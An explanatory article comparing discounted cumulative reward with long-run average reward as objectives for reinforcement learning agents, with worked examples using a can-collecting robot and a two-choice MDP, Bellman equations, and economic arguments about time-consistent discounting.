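# Average reward and cumulative reward as objectives for reinforcement learning agents

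## What it means to give an agent an objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Whatever the agent interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, instead of being told the correct action. A learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the reward it receives.

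Telling an agent to get more reward is an incomplete instruction. A task such as keeping a warehouse stocked has no end, so comparing two ways of doing it requires a rule for comparing two endless streams of rewards. One standard rule adds up the rewards but gives less weight to later ones, and the other takes the average reward per step over the long run. The two rules can favour different behaviour. Both also depend on whether what people want from an agent can be written as rewards, which may not always be possible.

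### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a reward and the next observation. A step can occur whenever the agent has something to decide, so steps need not last a fixed amount of clock time.

A standard example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. It observes its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, stand still and wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) go back to its charger. It gets a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

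By the usual convention, anything the agent cannot change at will is part of its environment. A robot's battery and motors are therefore part of the environment, although they sit inside its casing. So is the calculation of the reward, even when a chip on the robot performs it, because an agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no task left.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. One policy is "search when the battery is high, and recharge when it is low". Another is "search when the battery is high, and toss a coin between waiting and recharging when it is low".

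A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. After three steps, the robot's history might be (high, search), (high, search), (low, recharge). *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats each pair of an observation and an action as one transition, so this history has three transitions. The paper also lets a policy depend on the whole history, so "recharge on every tenth step, whatever the battery level" is a legitimate policy. Its histories contain no separate entry for reward. This keeps what happened separate from the score attached to it, which matters when someone asks whether a given score is the right one.

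### States and Markov decision processes

Histories grow without limit, and most of their contents don't affect what happens next. A state is a description of the present situation that includes everything from the past that still affects the future. For the can-collecting robot, the battery level is a state only if the chance of running flat depends on nothing else. If the battery also wears out with age, two robots with batteries of different ages can both read "low" but have different chances of running flat, so the battery level alone is not a state.

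Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door can occur in several places, each calling for a different action. Murphy points out that taking the entire history as the state always restores a proper state. But then no state ever occurs twice, so an agent that keeps a separate record for each state has no repeated visits to learn from. In practice, people use a summary of the history, such as the last few observations or the memory of a recurrent neural network.

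When the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP with a handful of states fits in a table. With some invented numbers, the robot's table looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High | 0.7 | 2 |
| High | Search | Low | 0.3 | 2 |
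| High | Wait | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low | 0.6 | 2 |
| Low | Search | High, after a rescue | 0.4 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 1 | 0 |

These seven rows, with a starting state, describe the environment completely. Together with a policy, they also determine the probability of every possible stream of rewards. They don't determine which policy is best, because someone still has to decide how a reward now trades off against rewards later. For example, searching on a low battery brings in two cans on average when it goes well, but it ends in a rescue four times out of ten. Recharging earns nothing now but makes safe searching possible on the next step.

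### Why an optimal policy needs an order on reward streams

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, so the term is meaningless without a way to rank policies. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an ordinary optimisation problem as a set of candidates and an objective function that gives each candidate a real number for its quality. In reinforcement learning the candidates are policies, and each policy produces a probability distribution over streams of rewards rather than a single number.

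A cautious way to compare two reward streams is step by step, calling one better if it is at least as high at every step and higher at some step. This rule is uncontroversial, but it ranks few pairs of streams. Suppose one stream gives a reward of 5 on the first step and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing on the first step and 1 on each of the next ten. Each is higher at some step, so the rule doesn't rank them. Almost every interesting decision involves giving up something at one time to get something at another, so the comparison has to be based on each stream as a whole.

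Because of chance, the same policy can produce a good stream of rewards on one run and a bad one on the next. The usual approach is to take the expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. This is a choice about how to treat risk, and it rests on axioms that a person's preferences may not satisfy.

The obvious way to summarize a whole stream is by its total. The two streams above have totals of 5 and 10, so we can rank them easily. Now suppose the robot runs forever, and that it collects exactly one can per step by waiting in a quiet corridor or exactly two by waiting near the canteen. After n steps the corridor policy has a total of n and the canteen policy has 2n, so the canteen is plainly the better place to wait. But both totals go to infinity as n grows, so we can't rank the policies by their final totals. Subtracting one final total from the other doesn't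 help either, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

A policy that collects one can every million steps also has an infinite total, so the total ranks it equal to the canteen policy. A reward stream that alternates between +1 and −1 has no total, finite or infinite, because its running sum alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

### Three ways to get a finite number

One way out is to make sure that the stream ends. A game of chess ends, and so does a trip through a maze. The name for such a self-contained run is an episode, and if it lasts T steps the objective is the plain expected total:

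E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ is the reward on the second, and E denotes expected value. T can vary between episodes. Murphy gives the example of chatbot conversations, whose length depends on what both sides say.

Discounting keeps the stream endless but shrinks the later terms. It multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, for each step of delay:

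E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Averaging also keeps the stream endless. It divides the running total by the number of steps and asks where the result settles:

the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]

All three rank the canteen above the corridor (with any γ in the permitted range, and any fixed episode length), so that example does not help in choosing between them. For tasks without episodes, the choice is between discounting and averaging, which *Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) presents as the two formulations of a continuing problem. Usage in the field is somewhat inconsistent. For example, Murphy's overview replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward when it introduces tasks that may go on forever, but later in the same chapter it writes the value of a state as an infinite discounted sum.

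### The reward hypothesis

All of this takes the rewards as given, but a person or group, called the designer, has to choose them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) describes this with two characters, Alice, who designs, and Bob, who learns. Alice has a task she wants done, but Bob receives only numerical rewards. The field's working assumption is that such rewards can always express what Alice wants.

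Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, stated that assumption in what is now called the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of ..." of one scalar signal that the agent receives, the reward. A scalar is a single number, as opposed to separate scores for speed, safety and cost.

Bowling and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Sutton, citing a 2004 statement by him, a 2017 statement by the computer scientist Michael Littman, and the 2018 edition of Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto. Abel and colleagues credit it to Sutton and Littman jointly. The wording is much the same in all of these sources.

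Bowling and colleagues relate Sutton's hypothesis to a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If intelligence is about achieving goals, and every goal is a matter of maximising expected reward, then a full solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish Sutton's hypothesis, which is about what goals are, from "reward is enough", a hypothesis David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021 about where intelligence and its abilities come from.

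As stated, the sentence is too vague to prove or refute. Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". "Cumulative sum" is also vague. Taken literally, it means the total reward, which is infinite for both the corridor and the canteen if the agent never stops. Bowling and colleagues therefore read it broadly, so that maximising an episodic total, a discounted sum or the average reward all count as maximising a cumulative sum. They take "well thought of" to mean that the rewards must rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

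Choosing the rewards and choosing how to summarise them are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose the office manager cares about cans and rescues in the proportions 1 to −3. The rewards are then settled, but we still have to decide whether the robot should maximise their discounted sum or their long-run average.

The other question is whether rewards can express a goal at all, and it can arise even where the choice of summary is trivial. Murphy describes agents that receive instructions in ordinary language in the video game Minecraft, such as to shear a sheep and obtain wool. It can be hard to tell from one moment of the game, or from one step to the next, whether the agent has carried out such an instruction. A reward based only on the latest step may then fail to show whether the agent succeeded, however one adds the rewards up.

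### A two-choice example

Comparing discounting with averaging requires a test case where the two can favor different actions. Naik and colleagues give a very small one called the two-choice MDP, which runs forever. The agent has a choice only in state 0, where it can go left or right. Every other state has a single action, so the agent follows the chosen path back to state 0 and then chooses again.

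Going left pays a reward of 1 immediately. Going right pays 2, but only after five time steps. Let both paths be loops that take five steps to return to state 0, and let every other reward be zero. An agent that always goes the same way then receives one of these streams:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
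| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The pattern repeats every five steps. Nothing in the environment is random, so "always left" and "always right" each produce exactly one stream, and we don't need expected values. These are the only two policies that pick a fixed action in each state. Other policies might toss a coin at state 0 or alternate between the loops.

The step-by-step rule cannot rank left and right, because left is ahead on step 1 and right is ahead on step 5. The plain total cannot rank them either, because after n trips round the loop it is n for left and 2n for right, and both grow without limit.

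## Discounted cumulative reward

The discounted value of a policy in a given state is the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], from following the policy from that state. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its size and a reward ten steps later for about 35%.

This sum is finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Let r_max be the largest absolute value a reward can have. The absolute value of the sum is then at most r_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …). Call the series in brackets S. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). Every discounted value therefore lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ).

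With γ = 0.9, for example, the corridor's one can per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the canteen's two cans per step are worth 20.

### The Bellman equation

Finding the best policy looks hard, because there are infinitely many ways to act over an endless run. The trick is to split off the first reward. The discounted sum equals R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …), and the part in brackets is just the discounted sum as seen from the next step. Let v*(s) be the highest discounted value that any policy can get from state s. Then

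v*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v*(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The equation is called the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and there is one for each state.

For the can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9, the solution is v*(high) = 15.75 and v*(low) = 14.17. In the low-battery state, the bracket is 13.32 for searching, 13.76 for waiting and 14.17 for recharging. Recharging is best, and its bracket equals v*(low), as the equation requires. With γ = 0.5, the robot should instead wait on its low battery forever, which is worth 2, because recharging and then acting optimally is worth only 1.77.

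### Why there is exactly one solution

The right-hand side of the equation also defines a procedure that turns any list of guessed values, one for each state, into a new list. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) calls this procedure the Bellman optimality operator and uses the fact that it is a contraction. If we measure the gap between two lists by their largest difference in any state, applying the operator to both lists leaves a gap at most γ times as large. The proof takes four steps.

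1. Take two lists, v and w, that differ by at most d in any state.
2. Fix a state and an action. The expected reward is the same in both brackets, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. That leaves γ times a probability-weighted average of the differences between v and w. An average of numbers no larger than d is itself no larger than d, so the two brackets differ by at most γd.
3. Now take the maximum over actions. Suppose action a has the highest bracket under v. Its bracket under w is at most γd lower, and the best bracket under w is at least as high as that. So the maximum under w is at most γd below the maximum under v. The same argument with v and w swapped shows that it is at most γd above.
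4. This holds in every state, so the two new lists differ by at most γd.

Suppose we run the robot's calculation with γ = 0.9 from two initial guesses, zero for both states and 20 for both states. The gap between the two estimates is 20 at first, 18 after one application of the operator, 16.2 after two, and about 0.1 after fifty.

The equation therefore can't have two different solutions. The operator leaves each solution unchanged, so it would leave the gap between them unchanged, but it must also shrink that gap by a factor of γ, so the gap must be zero. A solution exists because, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated application of a contraction converges to one from any starting guess. Value iteration computes the solution this way. With γ = 1, the proof shows only that the gap doesn't grow, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that basic value iteration may then fail to converge.

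The solution v* gives a policy that takes, in each state, an action maximising the bracketed term in the Bellman equation. This policy is deterministic (it involves no randomness) and stationary (it uses the same rule at every step). It is also optimal. By the Bellman equation, taking any action in state s and collecting v* from the next state onwards is worth at most v*(s). Applying this n times shows that, for any policy starting in s, the first n discounted rewards plus γⁿ times v* at the state then reached come to at most v*(s) in expectation. The last term vanishes as n grows, so the policy's discounted value is at most v*(s), even if it randomises or uses the entire history. For the policy that always takes a maximising action, each of these inequalities is an equality, so its value is v*(s).

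A single policy can maximize discounted cumulative reward from every state, so the same policy is best whether the agent starts with a high battery or a low one. Naik and colleagues credit Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus with proving this in 1959. The guarantee depends on the agent being free to choose its action in each state separately, so it may not hold for an agent that can't represent every policy.

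### The two-choice example with discounting

In the two-choice MDP, always going left gives a reward of 1 on steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, so its discounted value from state 0 is 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ⁵). Always going right gives a reward of 2 on steps 5, 10, 15 and so on, so its value is 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵).

| γ | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.487 | 1.218 |
| 0.9 | 2.442 | 3.204 |

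The denominators are the same, so we only need to compare 1 with 2γ⁴. These are equal when γ is the fourth root of one half, about 0.841. For smaller γ the agent should always go left, and for larger γ it should always go right. Alternating or choosing at random can't beat the better of these two policies.

At γ = 0.8, the optimal policy is to go left, even though this passes up half of the available reward on every trip. Naik and colleagues conclude that, for algorithms that pick the action with the highest discounted value, changing γ changes the problem that the agent solves. Someone who chooses γ is therefore choosing part of the objective and needs a reason for the choice.

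### What the discount factor can stand for

In some tasks, discounting is part of the task itself. One case is time preference, where someone values a reward less the later it comes. Money is the standard example. At an annual interest rate i, a payment of 1 next year is worth 1/(1 + i) today, so γ = 1/(1 + i) and i = (1 − γ)/γ. A γ of 0.95 per year corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3%.

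The model comes from a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. He multiplied the utility of income at time t by e^(−πt), where π is a constant rate, which is the same as using γ = e^(−π). *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) explains that Samuelson used the discounted sum as a step towards measuring utility from how a person spreads spending over time. He did not offer it as a theory of how people ought to treat the future, and he called the assumption that people maximise such a sum "completely arbitrary".

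γ can also stand for the risk that the run ends. Suppose that after each step, whatever the agent does, there is a chance 1 − γ that someone shuts it down for good. The agent collects the reward on step t only if it has survived t − 1 of these chances, which has probability γ^(t−1). Its expected total reward, with no discounting at all, is therefore

E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

This equals the discounted value, so an agent that maximises discounted reward in an endless task behaves like one that maximises total reward in a task that might end after any step. For instance, if the two-choice MDP has a 20% chance of ending after each step, the agent collects the 2 on the right with probability 0.8⁴, about 41%. The expected reward on the right is therefore 0.82, less than the certain 1 on the left.

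The equivalence holds only if the risk of termination is the same in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single γ misrepresents the risk when termination depends on what the agent does. For example, a robot that can fall down the stairs has a lower survival probability in the stairwell than in the office. One remedy is to model the risk in the environment as a transition to a terminal state. Another, used by Bowling and colleagues, is to let the discount vary by transition.

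Often neither interpretation applies. A warehouse operator, for example, may have no reason to value Thursday's orders less than Monday's and no plan to close. The agent's designers may still set γ to 0.99, because this keeps the sum of rewards finite and makes the Bellman operator a contraction. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting, since γ is then part of the solution method. It can also make learning less noisy, because the agent's estimates depend less on distant, unpredictable rewards. However, it introduces a systematic error that grows as γ falls.

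### The effective horizon

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the usual measure of how far into the future rewards matter significantly under a discounted objective. It is the sum of all the discount weights, so receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever has the same value as 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted rewards of 1. Under the termination interpretation, it is also the expected number of steps before the run ends.

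| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.107 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.000027 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still affect the value. When γ is close to 1, a reward at the horizon has a bit over a third of full weight. Dewanto and Gallagher give an upper bound of γ^τ × r_max/(1 − γ) on the total contribution of all rewards after the first τ steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, values can be as large as 100, and we have to look 459 steps ahead, more than four times the effective horizon, to be sure of getting within 1 of the true value.

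The effective horizon for a given γ also depends on the length of a time step. With γ = 0.99, it is ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second, but a hundred days for a stock-ordering system that acts once a day. To discount the future at the same rate per unit of time after halving the step length, an engineer has to replace γ with its square root.

### Why the weights are geometric

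Nothing so far explains why the weights should be 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, rather than another sequence that falls with delay. Economists often describe people's behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. As *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) sets out, the discount rate is then k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. Someone who discounts this way is impatient to get a reward today rather than tomorrow, but hardly cares whether it comes on day 100 or day 101.

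Suppose such a person has k = 1 and can choose between 100 on day 100 and 110 on day 101. The table shows what each offer is worth to them at two times.

| Judged on | 100 on day 100 | 110 on day 101 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/101 = 0.99 | 110/102 = 1.08 | 110 |
| Day 100 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | 100 |

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. They plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100, although only the date has changed. For example, if a reward delayed by d days is valued at 1/(1 + d) of its amount, the two offers tie nine days before the earlier payment, and from then on the $100 looks better.

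With geometric weights, the delay d until the earlier payment doesn't affect which payment the person prefers. The payments are worth 100γ^d and 110γ^(d+1), and dividing both by γ^d leaves 100 and 110γ. The person prefers the 110 whenever γ is above about 0.909.

If the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, geometric weights are the only ones that never reverse an agent's preference between two rewards as time passes. Let w(d) be the weight at delay d. The agent prefers a reward x at delay d to a reward y one step later if x/y is above w(d + 1)/w(d), and prefers y if x/y is below it. As time passes, d falls, so some pair of rewards will produce a reversal unless w(d + 1)/w(d) is the same for every d. If that constant ratio is γ, the weights are w(0), γw(0), γ²w(0) and so on.

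Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the continuous-time version of this. He considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan later. Unless the discount rate is constant, the consumer will generally abandon the original plan even if everything turns out as expected. Strotz attributed these reversals only to weights that change as a date gets nearer, not to extra weight on the date itself. For example, a person may put extra weight on champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and this causes no reversal because the birthday is equally special whenever the person makes the plan.

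According to Strotz, a consumer who notices the problem can sensibly either bind their future self in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those their future self will actually follow. Strotz admitted that, up to that point in his argument, he had given no reason why a person's discounting should take the convenient form.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started with preferences between whole consumption programmes for an infinite future. He needed to know only how the programmes ranked, as HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains. One of his postulates is stationarity: if two programmes begin with the same consumption, deleting that first period and moving everything else forward doesn't change which one is better. From this and a few other postulates, including continuity and sensitivity,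 he proved that the person must be impatient, at least over broad classes of programmes. Impatience thus follows from wanting a well-behaved ranking of infinite programmes and doesn't have to be assumed as a quirk of human psychology.

Stationarity concerns preferences held at one moment, whereas time consistency compares preferences held at different moments. If the agent gives each delay the same weight at every age, the two properties imply each other. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a new list of weights at each age. They prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when its list at every later age is a positive multiple of its original list over the remaining steps. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans, so it keeps to its original one.

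Time consistency alone therefore does not require geometric discounting. An agent is time-consistent if it weights all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores later ones, or if it gives the reward on step t the weight t^(−β), where β is greater than 1 and t counts from the start of the agent's life. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends this second scheme, called power discounting, because the effective horizon grows as the agent ages.

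But the best action may then depend on the agent's age as well as its state. In the two-choice MDP with β = 2, going left from step t is worth 1/t² and going right is worth 2/(t + 4)². The agent should go left on steps 1 and 6, and right from step 11 onwards. It planned this switch from the beginning, so its behavior is time-consistent, but no stationary policy can do the same. Requiring both time consistency and an objective that has the same form at every step leads to geometric weights.

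### How badly inconsistent weights can go wrong

A planner that counts the next few rewards equally and ignores the rest weights rewards by delay, but not geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such an agent never collects a reward. The agent can take a single reward at any time, and the reward is 1/2 on step 1, 2/3 on step 2, 3/4 on step 3 and so on. If it counts only the current reward and the next one, it waits on step 1 for the 2/3, then waits on step 2 for the 3/4, and continues this way forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 3/4 on step 3, because by waiting longer it would lose more to discounting than it would gain in reward.

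If the shortsighted agent knows that it is inconsistent, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game. One equilibrium of this game is to take the reward on any even-numbered step. The agent waits on step 1 because it expects to take the 2/3 on step 2, and it takes the reward on step 2 because it knows that it would not do so on step 3. Taking the reward on any odd-numbered step is also an equilibrium, and it yields only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium always exists in their setting, but they regard the lack of a unique one as another reason to use consistent weights.

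It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of weights, and Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting. They also prove that small departures from consistency do little harm. The loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next, so rounding errors in γ are safe.

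Hyperbolic weights can also produce infinite values in endless tasks. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a steady reward of 1 per step has infinite value, just as it does without discounting. Raising the weights to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum finite but does not prevent preference reversals.

### Ignoring the far future

The most serious objection to discounting is that any γ below 1 gives almost no weight to the far future. With γ = 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps away must be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate benefit to outweigh it. At 5,000 steps, the factor is more than 10²¹. An agent may therefore maximize its objective while slowly damaging a machine or using up something irreplaceable.

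Economists worried about discounting long before reinforcement learning existed. Strotz quotes William Stanley Jevons, who thought that people of good sense discount the future only for uncertainty, and mentions Arthur Pigou, who compared our view of the future to looking through a defective telescope. Dewanto and Gallagher ask a similar question about machines: whether it is ethical to run a policy forever when it is suboptimal only because someone chose the wrong objective.

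The natural reply, which Jevons allows, is that discounting can account for the uncertainty of future rewards. If there is a 1% chance at each step that everything ends, a reward 1,000 steps away has only a 0.004% chance of arriving. On this reading, the agent values a reward equally whenever it arrives, and gives later rewards less weight only because they are less likely to arrive.

I think this reply works when the risk is real and roughly constant, so it justifies particular values of γ but not discounting in general. A daily γ of 0.99 is right for a warehouse expected to last about a hundred days, but few warehouses have such a short expected life. If someone switches the robot off, its rewards stop, but the people in the building still have to live with whatever it did, so the chance of a shutdown is no reason to ignore later harm to them. And where an agent's own actions affect how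 long things last, a constant γ leaves out that effect, which we would want the agent to take into account. Lattimore and Hutter describe an alternative, due to Shane Legg and Hutter, in which there is no explicit discount and any risks or drawbacks of delay are part of the environment itself. The environment must then be one in which the expected total reward is finite.

If there is no such risk, the obvious remedy is to move γ closer to 1, where the discounted ranking of policies favours those with the highest average reward, but this makes learning harder. Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small grid-navigation task with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the discounted value of each action. Agents with a high γ took longer to learn, while those with a low γ settled on policies with lower average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher also cite a result that a lower γ is likely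 to help when rewards are rare, because it improves the agent's value estimates more than it worsens the objective.

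## Long-run average reward

The other way to handle an endless task is to drop γ and maximise the average reward. This average, also called the gain, is the limit of a policy's expected total reward over n steps divided by n, as n goes to infinity. The gain from a starting state s is written g(s). Every reward gets the same weight however late it comes, and the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor. In the two-choice MDP, always going left gives a reward of 1 every five steps, for a gain of 0.2, while always going right gives 2 every five steps, for a gain of 0.4.

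### When the running average never settles

The definition assumes that the limit exists, but for some reward streams it doesn't. For example, there is no limit if an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0 at each step and alternates between them in runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

| Latest run | Steps so far | Total reward | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Two 0s | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
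| Four 1s | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| Eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| Sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| Thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

Each run is one step longer than all the earlier runs combined, so it is always long enough to pull the average back. The running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

Such a stream still has a lower limit, the lowest level that its running average keeps returning to or approaching, and an upper limit, the highest such level. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) defines the average reward as a lower limit, so a policy's rating depends on its worst stretches. The choice of limit can change how policies rank. A steady reward of 0.5 per step beats the alternating stream on lower limits but loses to it on upper limits.

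This is rarely a problem in practice, because an agent has to keep track of time to produce these runs, which a stationary policy doesn't do. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the average reward of every stationary policy converges, and some stationary policy achieves the highest possible average.

### The share of time in each state

Over a long run, a policy's average reward depends on how often the agent is in each state and what it earns there. The list of long-run shares of time is the stationary distribution, written d(s). It has to reproduce itself from one step to the next:

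d(s′) = Σ d(s) p(s′|s)

Here p(s′|s) is the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ under the policy, and the sum is over all states s. Naik and colleagues write the average reward as Σ d(s) r(s), where r(s) is the policy's expected reward in state s.

If the can-collecting robot searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, 30% of its steps in the high state lead to the low state, and every step in the low state leads back to the high state, so d(low) = 0.3 × d(high). The shares add up to 1, so they are 10/13 for high and 3/13 for low. Searching earns 2 and recharging earns 0, so the gain is 20/13, or about 1.54 cans per step. The table compares this gain with those from the two other things the robot could do on a low battery.

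| On a high battery | On a low battery | Share of time high | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Recharge | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Search | Search | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Search | Wait | 0 | 1.00 |

The last policy maximises discounted reward at γ = 0.5, but in the long run the robot collects about a third fewer cans than it could.

The share of time an agent spends in a state can differ from its probability of being there at a late step. In the two-choice MDP, the agent is in state 0 only on steps 1, 6, 11 and so on. It spends a fifth of its time there, but its probability of being there on step n is always 1 or 0 and never approaches 1/5. A policy is periodic if it returns to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one.

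A state that the agent eventually stops visiting is transient, and its share is zero. For an agent that always goes left, every state on the right-hand loop is transient. States that the agent keeps returning to are recurrent.

### Bias

Two robots that follow the same policy have the same gain even if one starts with a high battery and the other with a low one, but the first robot collects more cans. The bias of a state measures this head start. It is the expected total by which rewards from that state exceed or fall short of the gain:

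h(s) = E[(R₁ − g) + (R₂ − g) + (R₃ − g) + …]

For the search-and-recharge policy, the bias is 0.36 in the high state and −1.18 in the low state. The difference equals the average reward of 1.54 cans per step. A robot that starts in the low state spends its first step recharging to the high state, so it always remains one step behind a robot that started there.

For a periodic policy, this sum never settles. The running sums for the two-choice MDP, starting in state 0, are as follows.

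| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left: reward − 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | |
| Always left: running sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always right: reward − 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | |
| Always right: running sum | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.8 |

The same five running sums repeat on every trip, so they have no limit. Lee and Ryu's definition of bias instead uses the long-run average of the running sums. This averaging is unnecessary for policies that are not periodic. At state 0, the bias is 0.4 for always left and −0.8 for always right.

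Left has the lower gain but the higher bias. Bias compares a policy's rewards with that policy's own average, and the left loop gives its reward at the start of each trip, while the right loop gives its reward at the end. Bias becomes useful for choosing between policies when their gains are equal.

### The average-reward Bellman equation

The discounted Bellman equation has a counterpart in which the gain takes over the role of γ:

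g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) ]

The unknowns are a number g and one number h(s) for each state. For the robot, they are the gain of 1.54 and the two biases above. In the low-battery state, the bracket is −0.57 for searching, −0.18 for waiting and 0.36 for recharging. The highest value, 0.36, equals the gain plus that state's bias, 1.54 − 1.18, as the equation requires.

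A solution to the equation identifies an optimal policy. The equation implies that, whatever the agent does in state s, its expected reward is at most g + h(s) minus the expected h of the next state. When we add this up over n steps, the intermediate h terms cancel, so the expected total reward is at most ng, plus h of the first state, minus the expected h of the last. When we divide by n and let n grow, both h terms go to zero, so no policy has an average reward above g. If the agent always takes a maximising action, each inequality becomes an equality and its average reward is exactly g.

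In the two-choice MDP, g is 0.4 and h(0) can be −0.8. The bracket at state 0 is then −0.4 for right and −1.4 for left. The difference of 1 is the reward the agent loses by taking the left loop once instead of the right.

Adding the same constant to every h(s) leaves the equation true, so h is never unique. For the same reason, the operator on the right-hand side is not a contraction. Two lists of guesses that differ by 10 in every state still differ by 10 after any number of applications. The estimates in plain value iteration also keep growing, by about g per round. Relative value iteration, which dates from 1963, prevents this growth by subtracting the value of a chosen reference state in every round.

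### Whether the agent can get back

The equation above has a single g for all states, which makes sense only if the best long-run average reward the agent can achieve doesn't depend on the starting state. Researchers classify MDPs by whether the agent can return to states it has left.

| Class | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Under each stationary policy, the agent ends up in one particular set of states, wherever it starts | Each stationary policy has one gain |
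| Communicating | From every state, some policy can reach every other state | The highest gain is the same from every state |
| Weakly communicating | As above, apart from some states that are transient under every policy | The highest gain is the same from every state |
| Multichain | Some stationary policy has two or more separate sets of states that the agent cannot leave | The gain can depend on the start |

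The two-choice MDP is unichain because every policy keeps returning to state 0. The robot's MDP is not unichain, because a robot that always waits stays in whichever battery state it starts in. That MDP is still communicating, since searching can run the battery down and recharging restores it. The classes therefore overlap, and some authors use "multichain" for any MDP.

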